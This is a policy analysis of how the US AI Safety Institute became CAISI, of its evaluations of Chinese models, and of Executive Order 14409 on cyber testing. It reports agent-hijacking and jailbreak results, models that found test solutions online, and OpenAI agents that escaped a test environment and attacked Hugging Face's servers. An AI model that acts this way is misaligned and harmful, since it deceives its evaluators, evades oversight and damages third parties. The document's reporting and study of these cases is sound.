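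Lutnick gave no examples. He is unlikely to have meant the institute's own work, because it had no power to regulate or censor companies. His complaint about regulation fits Biden's Executive Order 14110 better, since the order's reporting requirement was based on a national security law, but Trump had revoked the order more than four months earlier. Lutnick may also have been thinking of the limits on AI chip exports, which his department administered and OpenAI wanted to loosen for friendly countries.

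It is harder to find a basis for the charge of censorship. The closest is probably Biden's memorandum of October 2024, in which he asked testers to consider discrimination, but he also asked them to consider freedom of expression in the same passage.

A more generous interpretation, which removes the contradiction, is that Lutnick accepted national security as a reason for testing AI and objected only to officials who stretched the term to cover other aims. The mandate's short list of risks supports this, since it includes cyber, biological and chemical risks and leaves out privacy and discrimination. However, the mandate also gives the centre commercial work, such as opposing European rules that raise American companies' costs. Such rules may be unwise, but they are not attacks, and a body that tests for chemical weapons risks has no special expertise in opposing them. The mandate does not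 call this work national security, but it widened the centre's remit on trade while narrowing it on social questions.

Lutnick's sentence may have been meant mainly for opponents of regulation, who could take it to mean that the old institute was gone. A week later, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, described the change to the agency's own advisers in a drier tone. His slide in Burkhardt (2025), *NIST Announcements*, has three bullet points, which cover the planned reform, the centre's role as industry's contact and its place within NIST. The slide doesn't mention censorship, foreign regulation or dominance.

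### The same work or new priorities?

Observers who compared the centre's duties with the institute's tended to see continuity. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the primary role appeared "more or less the same", since the centre would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements, write guidance and act as industry's contact. It also described the renaming as one of several cases in which Biden-era activities had continued under different rhetoric.

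Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, went further. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In February Carson had called the feared cuts at NIST "a gift to China", so the institute's survival under any name was a relief. He also wanted Congress to give the centre more resources and authority, which gave him good reason to stress that its mission was intact and had backing from both parties.

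Carvão's first reaction was mixed. He thought the centre kept some of the institute's core objectives, and he was reassured by its emphasis on standards and industry collaboration. But he had doubts about the shift from safety, which can include a system's effects on society, to security, which he took to cover technical and operational matters. He also wanted Congress to fund the centre permanently and write its mission into law.

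A month later he was more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. They argued that a focus on security produces measurable work but may be too narrow, while "safety" implies a broader commitment to reducing harm and preventing catastrophe.

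They also argued that the government had ignored the public. They analysed 10,068 comments submitted for the AI Action Plan and found that nearly 94% of civil-society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies supported "accelerationism", meaning faster development with fewer restraints. The two groups did differ, but people who write to the government about AI are not a representative sample of the public, and their comments were about the whole Action Plan, not the institute's name. Most of the large companies' submissions did not support accelerationism, so industry looks less united than the article suggests.

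FedScoop and Carson are more convincing on weapons testing, where the mandate barely changed, and Carvão and his co-authors on the science of safety, social harms and work with other countries. In February, a former senior Commerce official had suggested to Axios that the two views could be compatible for a while. The official said that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little harm in the short term, but that the government would be in danger later if it could see less of what the most powerful models can do.

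### Britain's different version of "security"

Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute less than four months earlier. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The new name may have been a response to Vance, as the timing suggested, but Kyle gave other reasons for it.

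In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its scientists studied chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and how AI "could undermine human control". They did not look into freedom of speech or decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". Kyle warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

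The June announcement in Washington contained no similar warning. Kyle did share some American concerns. He said testing was not a barrier to market access or innovation, and he told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed.

Kyle presented the new name as a better description of existing work. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The same document announced a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on".

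If so, the institute gave up little. Kyle ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech, but he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, that his department dealt with bias through other programmes, such as a competition to fund ways of reducing discrimination by AI. Lutnick did not mention any other agency or programme that would take up the social questions his announcement left out.

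Kyle's letter also repeated a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. His use of "security" is therefore broader than the technical sense, which requires a hostile actor. By his definition, the institute's security work could include studying a model that escapes its developers' control. Carson had made a similar point about the British change, saying in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that "we can't be secure when AI is unsafe."

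The British institute's later description of its work is consistent with ministers' assurances, though such assurances are weaker evidence than research. The AI Security Institute lists testing of leading systems before their public release, work with companies on "safety and security", and more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions. In December 2025 it also reported on how many people in Britain turn to chatbots for emotional support, a subject well outside weapons and crime. The British government removed "safety" from the institute's name but left its researchers free to study most of what the word had covered, while the American mandate gave its researchers no comparable assurance.

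## What did the renamed centre do in practice?

In his announcement, Lutnick gave CAISI its tasks but left the choice of tests to its scientists. The main evaluations they published over the next year assessed Chinese models by comparing them with American ones.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre published the first of these on 30 September 2025, in response to a request in Trump's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

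The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that, despite DeepSeek's low prices, GPT-5-mini matched the best DeepSeek model's results for 35% less on average.

The tests of security in the technical sense produced larger differences. One set covered agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, such as a user's email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

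In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The centre also tested how often models repeated false or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. It built its own test because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

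Lutnick drew a broader conclusion, saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

### Was the comparison fair?

Some developers saw the work as political. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of back doors, spyware or data theft. NIST's summary reports no back doors, although the June mandate required the centre to look for them. But a model can be easy to hijack even if nobody has planted anything in it, so this objection does not affect the main security results.

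The choice of comparison models is more open to criticism. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and gpt-oss was the only open-weight American model in the group. The centre later published scores on eight benchmarks for all of these models except GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of them and lost on the two cyber tests. It also beat Opus 4 on three, but GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight. Much of the American lead in these figures therefore comes from GPT-5.

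The jailbreaking result has a related weakness, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals altogether and so hardly need a jailbreak. The hijacking result is less open to this objection, because the victim of a hijacking is the person running the model.

According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, the centre itself warned that including certain models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations. Those warnings are hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement.

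Its later work was more open about such choices. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, it published its rule for choosing an American model for the cost comparison. The rule excluded models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which companies charge. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, and the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also said it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick them to suit the results.

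The staff reported awkward findings about American models too. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on the centre's research blog, described models that solved test problems in ways the testers had not intended. On one set of cyber challenges, NIST recorded three cases in which GPT-5 found the solution online, one in which OpenAI's o3 did, and none for the DeepSeek models it checked. Getting a high score in an unintended way is a mild example of a central problem in alignment, so some of the centre's work still concerned alignment after it dropped the word "safety".

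### How far behind is China?

The next Chinese model CAISI evaluated was Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. CAISI had added questions since testing DeepSeek, so these figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's. It also found that Kimi had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 did. The published results included no hijacking or jailbreaking tests.

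By May 2026, when the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was measuring the distance between the two countries in months. It borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. The centre fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which put every model on a single scale. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On this scale a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good.

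V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a lag of only about two months. The centre's figure is probably better, because some of its tests were not public and developers are less likely to have trained on those. Still, any such figure depends on the mix of tasks.

Officials could use a lag measured in months as a score in a race, but it also matters for safety. If a closed American model can help an attacker, the lag gives a rough estimate of how long it will be before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

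Two assessments in July 2026 dealt with that danger more directly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model matched the cyber abilities of an American model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which staff asked it to build working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test is close to the virus case, but it measured how readily and fully a model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

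The other assessment, of Moonshot's Kimi K3, was a joint project with the British institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model's ability to attack a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulation had no active defenders, so success against a real company would be harder. The assessment came a year after the June 2025 mandate, which had not mentioned work with allied institutes.

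| Chinese models evaluated | Published | Abilities | Hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | Party narratives | Cost or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
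| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No | No |

The tests of hijacking, safeguards and cyber abilities continue the old institute's work. Its staff had already run hijacking tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to NIST. Those tests used simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools from researchers at ETH Zurich. The measures of cost, adoption and lag are mainly about national competition.

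The test of party narratives is harder to classify. People who ask a chatbot about politics benefit from accurate answers, whoever made the chatbot. But the centre tested only for the narratives of one foreign party, so a model that repeated another government's propaganda could have got a perfect score. None of the five published summaries reports a test of whether a model deceives its developers or resists correction.

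### Work with American developers

The centre's work on American models is harder to follow because much of it happens in private under voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said that frontier testing continued as it had under Biden. The centre's evaluations of Chinese models contain some indirect evidence of this. To measure what American models could do at full strength, staff ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off. The public cannot use those versions, so the companies presumably arranged access.

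The centre also had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing them, without explanation. The agreements may well have continued after the removal. Other partnerships were less controversial. NIST lists a partnership on evaluating AI during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, and a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined.

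The clearest product of this cooperation is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. It came from an agreement made in February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts wrote 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules. Most older tests use openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are realistic and ambiguous, because the same procedure may yield a useful or a dangerous substance.

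Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They were right about half the time, and the best about 67%. They often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was. When they recognised a possible danger, they usually answered anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

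DualChem is meant to help show how much a chatbot adds to what a novice could do alone. Accuracy on written questions is only indirect evidence of that, because the novice may have been able to find the same answer in a textbook, or may be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. But the benchmark does provide some evidence of whether safeguards work. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The company sells testing to governments, so it has a commercial interest in the form of cooperation it is promoting.

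### Budget and leadership

The centre does this work on a very small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer also counts half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the centre's funding for the year to about $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

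Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The companies decide what goes into these documents, so the centre may have reported findings that they left out.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Press accounts attributed his removal at least partly to his past work as a researcher at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026) says the Commerce Department gave no reason, and cites a report that the post was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while continuing to run NIST,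 and in November the centre still had no permanent leader.

### The halt in publication

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the centre had orders to stop publishing its evaluations. The article's headline linked the White House's tighter control to growing national-security concerns. Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack might help attackers choose their tools. But companies and outside researchers also use these findings to protect themselves.

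The halt was partial. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July, well after the Journal's report. Results on party narratives had already disappeared by the May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that change may have had a separate cause.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, raised the first objection from Congress on 26 June. He wrote that the centre had helped American leadership by publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and by warning businesses about DeepSeek's vulnerabilities. He supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing, but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible.

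Democrats followed in August. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, announced a letter in which five senators questioned the standards by which the administration judged a model's risk to national security. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the reported publication ban, the leadership changes and the removal of the testing agreements from the website. He also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. Under the Action Plan, the centre was to do this and publish the results "as appropriate", which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

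Budd and Khanna both argued that silence would weaken the United States against China, and neither relied mainly on the public's right to know about dangerous products. The competitive language that had helped remove "safety" from official documents thus also gave members of both parties a reason to demand published tests.

### Closer to the White House

By the autumn the White House was directly involved in running the centre, which by then had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months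 earlier. Some in Congress evidently knew that they were in charge, because Budd had addressed his June letter to them and only copied Lutnick.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The news agency's sources were two former officials who did not want to be named.

Critics fear that the White House could distort the centre's findings on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or suppress them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts serve the public best. Other observers think that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce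 Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where AI decisions are made.

Even independent experts are of little use if nobody consults them, and events earlier in 2026 give some support to the case for greater influence. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the technology could do, and the centre seems to have tested it, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

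The centre's distance from the White House had not protected it either, since Burns lost his job in April, long before the move. But being near the president gives the staff a better chance of being heard only if they can deliver unwelcome results, and the dismissal of a director over his former employer suggests they may not be able to. If the centre resumes publishing and reports serious faults in American models, the critics' fears will look exaggerated.

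### A bill to put the centre into law

Congress could make the centre harder to abolish or neglect. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill, which would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, although Congress would have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. According to Transformer, House spending rules were an obstacle to a larger figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more and promised to work on the amount before the bill advanced. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

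Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". A secure legal footing could also help it recruit. The bill would not require companies to act on the centre's findings. It calls for a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST, either to join another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in American companies' products.

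## Why did frontier-model testing return in 2026 as a cybersecurity measure?

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the administration's "first direct engagement" with pre-deployment evaluation. That is a slight overstatement, because CAISI had continued testing American models under voluntary agreements. But the order gave such testing Trump's formal backing, sixteen months after he had revoked Biden's AI order.

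Order 14409 presents testing as a way to defend computer networks and never uses the word "safety". It lets the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military systems, decide which models need attention.

### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, those still unknown to software makers, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI soon followed with GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had similar abilities. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the executive order to Mythos and says that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives.

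The danger fit the administration's language of security. It involved hostile actors, it put banks at risk, and testers could demonstrate it by having a model break into a system. Officials could take it seriously without reopening the arguments about bias, speech or extinction that they associated with "safety".

US officials began to act before they had written rules. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic had shared Mythos with 50 organisations and wanted to add 70 more. The White House opposed the expansion, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone, including the government.

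Several stronger ideas circulated that spring. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials also discussed having the Pentagon test models that federal, state and local governments use. The Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the spy agencies and Commerce disagreed about who should do the testing.

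### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead. Another source said that Trump hated regulation and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

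Trump's own supporters were also pressing him to go further. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just urged him to make testing mandatory, and Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft, which is nearly identical to the order Trump signed twelve days later. The important difference is that the draft gave the government access for up to 90 days and the final order for up to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with securing both the shorter window and the voluntary terms. He may have secured the voluntary terms earlier, because the leaked draft already included them, and its clause against licensing was word for word the same as in the final order.

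A 90-day review would have been a burden. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, the government would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

The argument about China is harder to assess. CAISI later estimated that China lagged by about four months in cyber abilities, and 90 days is a large part of that. But a review that delays a model's release doesn't necessarily delay work on the next one.

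### One model's path through the order

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model, whose weights it does not release. The model can find unknown flaws in browsers and write working attacks that exploit them. The company wants to give it to a few banks on 1 October and to the public later.

A model would first be tested on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which its developer could not see. The order tells the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, to create the benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Biden's order had based its threshold on computing power, which is a crude guide to danger but let a company work out before training whether a model would exceed it. A benchmark measures ability more directly, but only once there is a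 model to test.

The director of the NSA decides whether the model is above the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, complained that this step is not voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The order's text supports him, but the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model if its developer withholds it, and the order imposes no duties on the developers of labelled models. The label would matter mainly if customers or other agencies treated labelled models with suspicion.

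If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". In this example the partners are the banks, so the review would begin on 1 September at the earliest. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's.

The company and the government choose the partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, although elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such models for defence.

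These steps do not let officials stop the release if the results alarm them. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause does not affect any powers officials have under other laws.

### When the danger is not cyber

A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a dangerous biological virus would not be a covered frontier model under the text of the order, because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. The company could still take it to CAISI, whose 2025 mandate includes biological risks, but the 30-day access and the joint choice of partners would not apply.

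The framework that agencies wrote that summer may be broader. The White House has not published it, but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks", so officials could probably choose whether to include the virus case.

A tendency to deceive is even less likely to bring a model under review, because neither the order nor CAISI's mandate calls for tests of it. A model with modest hacking ability stays below the threshold no matter how often it lies to its developers.

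A cyber benchmark can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, but not whether it would do so without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal testing environment and, unasked, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) summarises an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI evaluation groups, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 took part in the attack.

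A company can also stay outside the process by making its model open-weight. On 4 August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude such models. The same day the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Officials said they might include open models later, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026). The exclusion is odd as a security measure, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing is most useful before release. The exclusion matters less for Chinese models, whose makers would be unlikely to volunteer and which CAISI can download anyway.

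### Testing in 2024 and in 2026

| | Arrangements in 2024 | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | AI Safety Institute, with the NSA on classified cyber tests | NSA designates models; NIST has a consulting role |
| Risks named | Cyber, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour | Cyber |
| How a model comes in | Company's agreement with the institute | Secret threshold, then the company's consent |
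| Publication | Agreements did not provide for public transparency | Benchmark classified, framework unpublished |
| Legal duty to report | Yes, for models above a computing threshold | None |
| Penalty for refusing tests | None | None in the order |

The Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes Order 14409 as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, and gives protecting AI from cyberattack as an example of security. That example fits the order only partly, since the benchmark measures what a model can do to other people's computers. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German news site heise online, made a similar point, finding a "gaping hole" where the security of AI itself should be. A presidential memorandum of 5 June partly filled that gap by telling defence and intelligence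 agencies to help secure data centres and AI technology. The memorandum also calls for the AI systems those agencies use to be "steerable, and controllable", so the government kept some of the language of alignment for its own tools.

Trump's Order 14409 put less formal pressure on developers than Biden's reporting rule had in 2024, but events ten days after Trump signed it made refusing testing look riskier than the order's text suggests.

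On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Public access stopped worldwide within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy, a non-profit now suing for the framework's text, the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for "trusted partners", whom agencies chose but did not name. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

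Other companies cooperated that summer. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and that Google provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. These companies may have cooperated willingly, and OpenAI had accepted testing since 2024, but they had just seen a competitor lose its best products in an afternoon. TechTarget also questions whether companies that sell to the government feel free to refuse an agency whose contracts they want.

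### Did the agencies meet the August deadline?

The order gave agencies until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

There is less evidence about the benchmark, because the official's sentence was about the framework and the threshold would be secret in any case. In September a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had in effect defined a covered model by telling companies they would know when they were making one. The NSA may have had a working threshold by then, but the source did not know of one.

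The White House showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms in meetings on 4 August. Staff did not let them scan or photograph the document, so even these companies had to rely largely on memory. People at the meetings told Axios that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limited access for employees. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of its unreleased model, a use that many earlier proposals for governing AI had overlooked.

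It is uncertain which companies take part. Nolan reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House declined to say who had agreed. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," without naming any developer. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that companies had begun to provide models through it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

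### A modest order or a licence in disguise?

The practical case for the order is that defenders need a head start. If a bank can use a powerful model to find flaws in its own systems a few weeks before criminals get a similar tool, it has time to repair them. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate these repairs, and the White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. Cairncross argued for keeping the arrangements flexible, saying a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours.

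Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft even with its 90-day window. They accepted that review would delay participants, that officials could use the choice of partners to pick winners, and that a voluntary scheme might become a template for a mandatory one, but they thought the cyber threat justified these drawbacks. They also argued that if the order were cancelled, officials would still seek access, but case by case and through back channels, an alternative that the former White House adviser Dean Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless". They predicted that after a serious attack, a panicked White House would improvise something harsher.

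Frazier and Rozenshtein were right to fear improvisation, but signing the order was not enough to prevent it. The directive to Anthropic came after Trump had signed, though the framework was not yet due. Frazier and Rozenshtein also wanted rules that people could contest, but outsiders still cannot contest them because the framework has since been kept secret.

The law also limited what Trump could do. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without invoking an existing statute, and the order invokes none. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act even to require reports. The voluntary terms were therefore partly a legal necessity, unless Trump was willing to use a similar power or ask Congress for a new one.

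Some critics thought the order too weak to matter. CSIS noted that the main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended existing practice to more agencies. CSIS also questioned why the Treasury was leading the clearinghouse when most of the government's cyber expertise lies elsewhere. The Brennan Center doubted that CISA could do its part after losing a third of its staff.

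Free-market critics had the opposite worry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the secret framework a "de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. His concern about arbitrariness is well supported, since nobody outside the process can read the criteria. His claim about burden is weaker, because Biden's order imposed a legal duty and this one does not, though Anthropic's experience in June may be a counterexample. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, which would help the large companies that Vance had said safety rules protected.

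Almost every side complained about the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, said the work belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Officials have a good reason to hide the benchmark, because publishing it might help attackers or let developers train their models to score below the threshold. That does not justify hiding the rules of participation, which the White House acknowledges are not classified. The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, a gap the Hugging Face attack had made obvious.

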